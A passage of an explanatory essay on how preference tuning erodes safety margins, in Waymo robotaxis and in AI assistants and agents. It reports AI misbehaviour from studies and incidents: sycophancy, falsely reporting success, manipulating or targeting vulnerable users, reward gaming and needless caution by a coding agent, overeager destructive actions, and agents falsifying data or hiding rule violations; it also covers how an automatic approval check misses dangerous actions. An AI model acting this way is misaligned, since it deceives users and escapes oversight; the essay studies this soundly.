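Other things changed around the time people noticed the new driving style. According to Waymo (2025), new federal crash-reporting rules took effect after June 16, 2025. Waymo also drove a growing share of its miles in Los Angeles and Austin, and added Atlanta. A software release that made the cars less safe could easily go unnoticed. At four million miles a week, two weeks of driving produce about five injury crashes, so even doubling that number would hardly affect the total. Outsiders could make a better comparison,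 city by city, with the crash and mileage files Waymo publishes.

### The dangers of a timid car

Crash rates may have held steady because excessive caution is dangerous too. Margines said Waymo had expected a trade-off between obeying every law and keeping trip times reasonable, but had found none, because "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". SFist said it had not seen the data behind this claim.

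The argument makes sense for the driver behind. Someone following a car expects it to go when the way is clear, and needs about 1.5 seconds to react if it stops for no visible reason. Waymo does least well in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, 48 percent fewer than the human benchmark, compared with 96 percent fewer at intersections. If many of the 88 happened because a Waymo braked needlessly, a car that hesitates less should have fewer of them. But Waymo's table doesn't separate crashes in which its car was in front from those in which it was behind.

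Pedestrians may find an assertive car less predictable. Schreiber said the acceleration caught him off guard, and he had preferred the cars when they strictly followed traffic laws. Human drivers also roll through stop signs and creep into crosswalks, so a car can match what people expect without being safe.

Hesitation also causes harm. The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data.

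Sudden braking can hurt the people inside. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers from unexpected braking and swerving at Waymo and its competitor Zoox in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work, though the stop may have saved the children. Braking for objects that aren't there is a perception error, and better perception would prevent it without making the car more assertive.

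Tesla's argument for looser rules applies here, since an assertive robotaxi may replace more human driving. Suppose assertive driving raised Waymo's injury crash rate by a tenth, from 0.67 to 0.74 per million miles. Over 100 million miles, that would cause about seven extra injury crashes. Moving a little over two million miles from human drivers to Waymo would prevent as many. The argument holds only if Waymo's comparison with human drivers is fair and the new riders would otherwise have used human-driven cars.

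### School buses

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car correctly waiting for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

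The feature was not new, but the fault appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The immediate trigger was therefore a prediction error. The error did harm because the software prioritized not obstructing others over staying stopped, and Ludwick gave the same concern about obstruction as a reason for making the cars assertive. The report does not connect the release to the assertive tuning, and a rider would have gained only a few seconds.

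Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 illegal passes in a letter, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, the student was still in the road, according to a statement quoted by Government Technology. Waymo's sensors for avoiding people kept working, but a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

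Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This comparison helps put the risk in proportion, but human drivers set a low standard. On January 12, 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo and five other vehicles in Austin passed a bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove on. In this case, the car drove cautiously and the human check failed.

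### Closed lanes and a flooded road

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Phoenix cars did not recognize the signs. The Bay Area cars failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, according to the same report.

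Steering into a closed lane to avoid another hazard is misplaced caution more than impatience. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", which also suggests confusion.

Waymo paused its freeway service, updated the software and resumed in late June, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. In one week, three cars entered a closure on U.S. Route 101, and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone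 incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

Trying to pass the police looks the most like assertive driving. The car may have treated them as slow traffic to pass, as it would a delivery truck, or the software may not have recognized what the police were doing. The video can't show which. Two recalls followed. One covers all 4,488 cars for entering closed lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep them off freeways. The other, for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, already had a fix by then.

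An earlier recall followed an incident in April 2026, when an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The fault therefore lay in how the software responded to the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) doesn't explain why the car did not stop.

| Case | Fault identified | Link to assertive driving |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, fall 2025 | Prediction error and wrong priority | Plausible, through the aim of not blocking others |
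| School bus, January 2026 | Remote worker's wrong answer | None apparent |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Car slowed but did not stop | Unclear |
| Closed ramps, April 2026 | Failure to recognize signs | None apparent |
| Construction lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Weak |
| Closed lanes, fall 2026 | Not established | Unclear |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Not established | Plausible but unproven |

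Recalls also began before the cars became assertive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers low-speed collisions with gates and chains by cars running software from before November 2024, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* mentions other recalls involving utility poles and towed vehicles. Waymo drove nearly twice as far in the year to June 2026 as in all the years before, so more recalls don't necessarily mean more risk per mile. It had also started driving on freeways. They shorten trips, which riders presumably like, but offering them before the cars could handle lane closures may have reduced safety more than any change in driving style.

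### A gain that could hide a loss

Assertive driving can add crashes even while the overall crash rate falls. Suppose better software would have cut Waymo's crash rate by 30 percent, but assertive driving added 15 percent to the crashes that remained. The rate would still fall by about 20 percent (0.70 × 1.15 = 0.805). Waymo would have traded part of its safety gain for quicker trips and smoother traffic, as drivers in Melman's simulator did when their lane became wider. Crash totals aren't enough to detect this tradeoff, because they don't show how the newer software would have performed with the older, more polite style.

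Based on the record, a large rise in crashes on city streets is unlikely, at least through June 2026. The record does not cover the software behind the freeway incidents that fall. Waymo chose to make its cars more assertive, so that shift was not drift. The school-bus fault was closer to drift, because a change to the prediction software removed a safety margin that nobody had decided to give up. But the margin disappeared suddenly, and Waymo corrected the fault within three months of the release.

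Detecting a gradual loss of safety margin would require comparing how closely the cars pass pedestrians, and what gaps they accept in traffic, from one software release to the next. Waymo's sensors collect this data on every trip, but crash reports don't include it. A car could pass pedestrians at half its earlier distance without appearing in those reports, as long as it never touched anyone.

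## Do AI assistants and software agents drift the same way?

Riders may have had little direct influence on how Waymo's cars drive. In April 2025, however, OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on its users' ratings, and the model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. As users of software agents gain experience, they let the agents do more without approval but also interrupt them more often, so it is unclear whether the users have become less careful.

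### The update that test users liked

The model was GPT-4o. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

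Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An assistant that will disagree with users provides a safety margin because it adds a check before they act on a bad idea.

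A small change in how much one signal counts can remove that check. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. An honest reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest reply wins 1.20 to 1.15 if liking counts half as much as quality, but the flattering reply wins 1.33 to 1.28 if liking counts 0.7 times as much.

OpenAI's release checks did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it released the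 model.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who presses thumbs-up has read the advice but not yet lived with its consequences, much as a robotaxi rider rates a trip without learning its crash risk. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

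The episode resembles drift in that nobody at OpenAI chose to make the model more sycophantic, and the company expected the update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance. But the change was sudden, and user feedback helped expose it, since people can notice flattery more easily than a crash rate of two in a million.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and to announce even subtle updates.

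### Experiments with simulated users

Before this episode, researchers had shown that training on user feedback could produce worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. In each of several rounds, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations using Kahneman-Tversky optimization, the method used for Chen's driving planner.

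In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This behavior is harder for users to detect, because they eventually discover a missing ticket but may never realize that the assistant steered them away from buying one.

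In another setting, users discussed problems such as substance abuse, and only 2 percent of them gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

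Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, not real people, and designed them to reward harm. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness in user feedback, but they do not measure how common such weaknesses are. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model, behaved similarly.

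In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as they competed for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The table shows results for the method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI model checked the messages for false claims.

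| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of messages. The paper's abstract describes this as "188.6% more disinformation", which is correct but sounds more dramatic. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while also winning more often. Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims but hardly won more often, so false claims and win rates did not always rise together.

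El and Zou did not report results for a copy trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase could come from further training of any kind. To test whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste, they ran 925 comparisons. People chose the trained Llama model's sales descriptions 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly its win rate in the simulation. This supports the simulated win rates, but it doesn't show whether the false claims influenced anyone.

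### Do people actually prefer flattery?

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring ones. Suppose 30 percent of the original model's replies to a mistaken user agree with the mistake. Training will make agreement more common if 40 percent of the highest-scoring replies agree, and rarer if only 20 percent do.

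Human raters may not favor flattery as consistently as this explanation seems to require. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined up to 50,000 examples from each of several datasets, including votes by users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. People often preferred a response that supported the user's claim when the claim was valid, but this preference depended on the claim's validity and content, which weakens the idea that raters simply reward agreement. A model trained on many valid claims could still learn to agree in general, even when the user is wrong.

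Sycophancy can also emerge without any human preference for it. In many training pipelines, one AI model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model trained this way became more sycophantic when the model writing the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one writing the rejected answers, even though the training data were neutral. This happened with direct preference optimization and six other methods, so a developer who finds that a model is sycophantic can't assume that user preferences caused it.

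Tuning for engagement does not always make a model worse. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of improving conversational models that served millions of people. Engagement grew over nine months, while violations of instructions fell by 78 percent. Some rounds made the models preachy, prone to overusing emojis or too quick to refuse requests, and later rounds corrected this. But a model that follows instructions better doesn't necessarily challenge bad plans better, and it might also flatter better when someone wants that.

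### A coding agent that learned too much caution

The programming tool Cursor is the closest real example of an agent learning from its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company turns users' responses to its agent, Composer, into reward signals. The company can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In one test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

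Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The company had discarded training examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Had the reward stayed the same, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline because they tracked the edit rate separately from the reward, and they changed the reward to stop it.

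A quirk in the company's formula caused this drift toward caution, not users who wanted to answer more questions. The case also suggests how quickly an agent could drift the other way. At one release every five hours, the 35 releases that doubled the crash risk in the earlier robotaxi example would take about a week. Cursor tests each version for significant regressions before releasing it, but the improvements it published were in kept edits, dissatisfaction and speed, none of which measure whether Composer had become more likely to run a dangerous command.

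### From approving to watching

Users' habits can also weaken a check while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of Claude Code when users still had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40 percent.

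Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, but the figures don't rule out complacency. Users interrupted most often to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Someone can watch closely for wasted time and still miss a dangerous command. Experienced users now do much the same job as drivers supervising driver assistance, who tend to pay less attention than people driving manually. People who stay for 750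 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

People may also intervene less because the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The evidence of complacency is stronger for individual permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97 percent. The share refused had fallen by more than half, although a better agent would also propose fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic's paid testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more prompts.

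But the same people do review plans carefully. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan arrives once and affects everything that follows, so it is worth reading, whereas individual prompts can arrive dozens of times a day and almost all are harmless.

Many users get rid of the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands automatically, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A programmer can write such a rule without being reckless. Tired of approving the same test, they might add a rule for the programming language it uses, which also covers a script that deletes files.

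### Agents that do too much

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, from a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

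Users may well encourage this by rewarding agents that finish the job without asking. But the published examples don't show that preference tuning caused the behavior, and a list of incidents isn't enough to tell whether they are becoming more common.

To catch such actions, Anthropic built the automatic check that later replaced prompts as the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as an option in March. The check has two stages. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by employees, nearly all of them harmless. The second stage reviews whatever the first one flags. This review cut needless blocks to 0.4 percent, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent, measured on 52 real cases of overeagerness.

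The looser check could still be the safer choice because people may switch off a stricter one, which is also the reason Tesla gives for looser rules. If everyone kept the looser check, 17 percent of dangerous actions would get through. With the stricter check, 6.6 percent would get through for users who kept it and 100 percent for those who switched to no check at all. The looser check would therefore be safer if more than about 11 percent of users would switch. These rates are rough because they rest on only 52 dangerous actions, but Anthropic could see both kinds of error before deciding, so this was a deliberate tradeoff rather than drift.

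Results from real use also favor the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, though, which would raise its percentage. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve everything but notes that it still lets some dangerous commands through.

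### Breaking rules to reach a target

Agents also break rules when given a target they can't reach honestly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial each day, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided without evidence that these results were data entry errors and overwrote all 25 with lower values.

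Twelve models, most since replaced by newer versions, broke rules at rates ranging from 0 percent of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8 percent (Grok 4.20). Most of the models that broke rules judged the majority of their own violations to be unethical when the researchers asked them separately, so ignorance of the rules explains little. Context had a large effect. Agents manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent for a very similar task involving a grant renewal.

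The researchers also compared nine models with their predecessors. Violations increased in four product families and decreased in five, so newer models weren't consistently worse. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's violation rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 percent, and GPT's rose from 6.3 to 21.2 percent. The benchmark can't show what caused these changes. It also can't show how often the agents would have broken the same rules without a target, because every scenario includes one.

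Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pressure more directly in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 open models office tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still needed a second signature. In the pressure condition, they instructed the agent not to stop until the work was fully done and sent it up to six automated reminders to return to work.

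| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Whether agents broke a rule depended more on where the rule appeared than on pressure. Agents had nearly always seen the document's rule before they broke it, and in most of the cases the researchers examined, they had written it down first. Results also varied between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 percent of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 percent.

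Violations are a late sign of trouble. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) uses a scale that runs from justified refusal through "ambivalent bargaining" to breaking the rule. A rise in bargaining could serve as a warning, as near misses do on the road.

Unlike a learned preference, a target in a prompt leaves the model unchanged, and the person running the agent can remove it. Preference tuning alters the model, so everyone who uses it gets the new behavior, including people who never wanted it. The agent in these benchmarks also breaks a rule it was given, whereas a model trained on ratings may lose a safety margin that no rule describes, because the ratings never measured it.

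Still, preference tuning could make such behavior permanent. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent broke a rule only under pressure. In 60 of those runs, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. A user who read such a report would see a finished task and no problem, and would probably rate the work highly. If a developer trained on those ratings, the model could learn to break rules even without pressure, just as the booking assistant learned to claim success. The benchmarks don't test this, because they evaluate finished models instead of training new ones.

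### How far the comparison with driving goes

Safety margins are easy to lose with software agents, as they are on the road, because people constantly encounter the small annoyance that protects them and hardly ever see the harm it prevents. A programmer who approves every prompt without reading it, like a driver who follows too closely, will usually get through the day without damage, and each uneventful day makes the habit seem reasonable.

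However, most mistakes by agents are easier to repair than a crash. Programmers, for example, can restore old versions of their files. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions in a task would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Many of these would be emails the user wanted to send, so the risk of harm is far lower.

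Users also notice many failures immediately. If code doesn't run, the person who asked for it can complain the same day. Ratings can then improve safety, because the person giving them is also the one harmed. They stop helping when the agent hides what it did or when someone else is affected. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, an agent published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then told the user that the update was still a draft.

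| Agent's action | Can the user undo it? | Does the user see the harm at once? | Resemblance to risk on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking code in a project with saved versions | Usually | Often | Weak |
| Deleting shared work from a server | Only if a copy exists | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | If they discover it in time | No | Moderate |
| Supporting a reckless personal decision | Often not, once they have acted | Rarely | Strong |
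| Emailing customers without approval | No | Not if the agent's report hides it | Strong |

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic studied. Agents that handle payments, medical records or messages to customers can undo fewer of their actions and can harm more third parties. Approval habits that lead to an hour of repairs for a programmer could do lasting damage in these areas.

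## Which constraints keep preference from reducing safety?

A company can keep learning from its users if it decides in advance what their preferences may not change. It can build that decision into the training goal, a ranking of rules, a minimum following distance or the settings menu. A fixed limit holds up better against a strong preference than a penalty for risk does. But somebody has to set the limit, and users find ways around limits they dislike.

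### A penalty or a limit

The simplest way to include safety in preference tuning is to subtract a penalty for risk:

maximize: preference - w × risk

The weight w is the price of one unit of risk. The alternative is to set a limit:

maximize: preference, as long as risk ≤ limit

With a penalty, a large enough gain in convenience can outweigh any amount of risk. In the robotaxi example, each step toward a brisker driving style saved riders a minute and doubled the crash rate, starting from one crash per million trips. Suppose the company either charges itself $50,000 per crash or limits itself to two crashes per million trips. The table shows the resulting crash rate under each policy as riders value their time more.

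| Value of a minute to riders | Crashes per million trips, with the penalty | Crashes per million trips, with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 8 | 2 |
| $0.67 | 16 | 2 |
| $1.00 | 32 | 2 |
| $1.67 | 64 | 2 |

Riders don't bear all the harm from the extra crashes. If they did, the crashes might be a fair trade for a brisk ride, though riders' ratings can exaggerate how much time it saves.

A limit on crash risk can still let safety decline. If the limit is two crashes per million trips, a company that starts at one can double its rate and still comply. Tuning for preference doesn't reward staying below the limit, so it will tend to push risk up to it. Crashes are also too rare to show whether a company is within the limit, so in practice the limit has to apply to something that can be measured more often, such as near misses or following distance.

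Some scores combine the two forms. In the NAVSIM score that DriveDPO uses, an at-fault collision reduces the total to zero, but good progress can make up for a short time to collision.

### A price that adjusts itself

Most training methods can only maximize a single score, so developers need a way to turn a limit into a price. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ:

maximize: preference - λ × (risk - limit)

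Here λ works like the weight w, except that it changes during training. It rises while risk is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while risk is under it. In the robotaxi example, if riders valued a minute at $0.33, the price per crash would have to be above about $167,000 to keep the company from exceeding two crashes per million trips. If they valued it at $1.00, the price would have to be above $500,000. With a fixed weight, somebody would have to notice the change in riders' tastes and raise the price by hand.

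*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this method to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and labeled each response as harmful or harmless. A reward model learned to predict helpfulness, and a cost model learned to predict harm, with scores above zero for harmful responses. Training then raised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

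After three rounds, harmful responses to a set of test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because from the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to its training. But they also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did less well than the multiplier.

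The limit applied only to harm that the cost model detected. In the second and third rounds, the cost model was wrong on about 15 percent of responses. A robotaxi company that trained a cost model on its riders' sense of danger would have a bigger problem, since riders can't feel a crash rate of two in a million.

### What an average can hide

The researchers originally wanted a stricter rule, under which no response could be harmful. Because that is hard to guarantee in training, they limited the average cost, a measure of harm, instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on the average can still allow harmful responses, a problem it calls "safety compensation". If a model gives two responses with costs of -10 and 5, the average is -2.5, which meets a limit of zero although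 the second response is harmful.

The same arithmetic allows rare disasters. If 999 responses each have a cost of -1 and one has a cost of 500, the average is about -0.5, and the model passes.

Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as zero, so that very safe responses can't make up for harmful ones. In their two-response example, this raises the average cost to 2.5, and the model fails the limit. They also trained a model whose average cost was already under the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training it with the limit on average cost made it no safer, but counting negative costs as zero reduced the number of unsafe responses.

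*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives more confidence that a trained model meets its safety limit, but that limit still applies to average harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. Developers can also give more weight to the worst cases, for example by counting only the most harmful few percent of responses.

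Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven weightings. The cost model classified 93 percent of responses as safe with the average limit from *Safe RLHF* and 97 percent as safe with the weighting that counted only the worst cases. That weighting made the worst responses less harmful, but the average cost was slightly higher, so an average limit would have rated the result as worse.

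But the improvement was modest. Two of the seven weightings produced fewer safe responses than the average limit did, and the version that focused on the worst cases was less helpful. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, an AI judge found that version less harmful than the *Safe RLHF* model in 29 percent of comparisons and more harmful in 25 percent.

The training rule is also weaker than the ideal behind it. It adds up the new model's gains across levels of harm without subtracting its losses, so with equal weights, a large gain on mild harms could hide a loss on severe ones. Chittepu and colleagues report that such losses typically shrink toward zero during training. No weighting can help with harm that never appears in the data. If one response in a million is disastrous, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including one.

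### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

With ranked rules, a company doesn't have to give safety a numerical weight against other goals. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a system they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly a possible path would break it, with zero meaning full compliance. In the simplest kind of rulebook, the car compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

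Suppose an object partly blocks the lane. One path stays in the lane but passes close to the object, and another crosses the lane line to leave more room. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and stays in its lane if the ranking is reversed. Avoiding a collision ranks above both, so no amount of saved time can justify hitting the object, whereas a large enough saving could if the car used weighted scores instead.

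Rankings also make some bad trade-offs easier to recognize. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interprets this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A rulebook that ranks comfort last would not allow that trade-off.

A strict ranking needs thresholds, though, because every trip carries some risk of a collision. If the slightest reduction in that risk outranked all progress toward the destination, the car would never move. The rules have to define how much clearance is enough. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from data so that the car fits in with local driving culture. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking.

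That argument works only for collisions the car can predict, and clearance exists largely to prevent the ones it can't, such as when a cyclist suddenly wobbles. If local drivers pass cyclists at half a meter, a car that learns its clearance threshold from them could do the same without breaking any rule.

Chang and colleagues tested how people's preferences would change a ranking of driving rules. They sorted the rules into groups and compared the ranking with people's choices between possible paths in 92 traffic scenes. The default ranking agreed with 81 percent of the choices. When they kept the most safety-critical rules on top and reordered the other groups for each scene, agreement rose to 86 percent.

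In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default ranking favored a lane change to keep more distance from them, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, so the tuned ranking put predictability above distance. Those people may have been right, since a sudden swerve can endanger someone else, but the pedestrians were third parties who had no part in the choice.

### Learning preferences within traffic rules

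Preference learning can also treat traffic rules as fixed and learn only from the choices the rules allow. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) expresses rules as logical formulas, such as one that requires a full stop before a stop sign. Each formula gives a path a positive score for following the rule and a negative score for breaking it.

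One method learns a rider's preferences by multiplying parts of the score by positive weights. If a legal stop scores 2 and a rolling stop scores -1, weights of 0.1 and 10 change the scores to 0.2 and -10. No positive weight can make a negative score positive, so a path that follows the rule always scores higher than one that breaks it, even if the rider prefers rolling stops.

The researchers asked eight people to choose between pairs of legal paths in two simulated scenes. The method predicted 77 percent of new choices at a stop sign and 91 percent at a pedestrian crossing, roughly matching or slightly outperforming two ordinary methods. Using one participant's data, the researchers then tested whether each method would pick a legal path over an illegal one at the stop sign. Their method always did, while the ordinary methods, which had seen only legal paths in training, did so 40 and 31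 percent of the time.

Adding illegal paths to the training data raised those figures to 87 and 100 percent. An ordinary method can therefore learn a rule from enough examples, but it can't guarantee that it will follow the rule in a new situation. Karagulle and colleagues have not yet used their learned scores to drive a car. Their guarantee also covers only what the formulas specify, so if a rider likes to stop with the bumper a few centimeters from the line, the method can learn that preference.

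### How much distance is enough?

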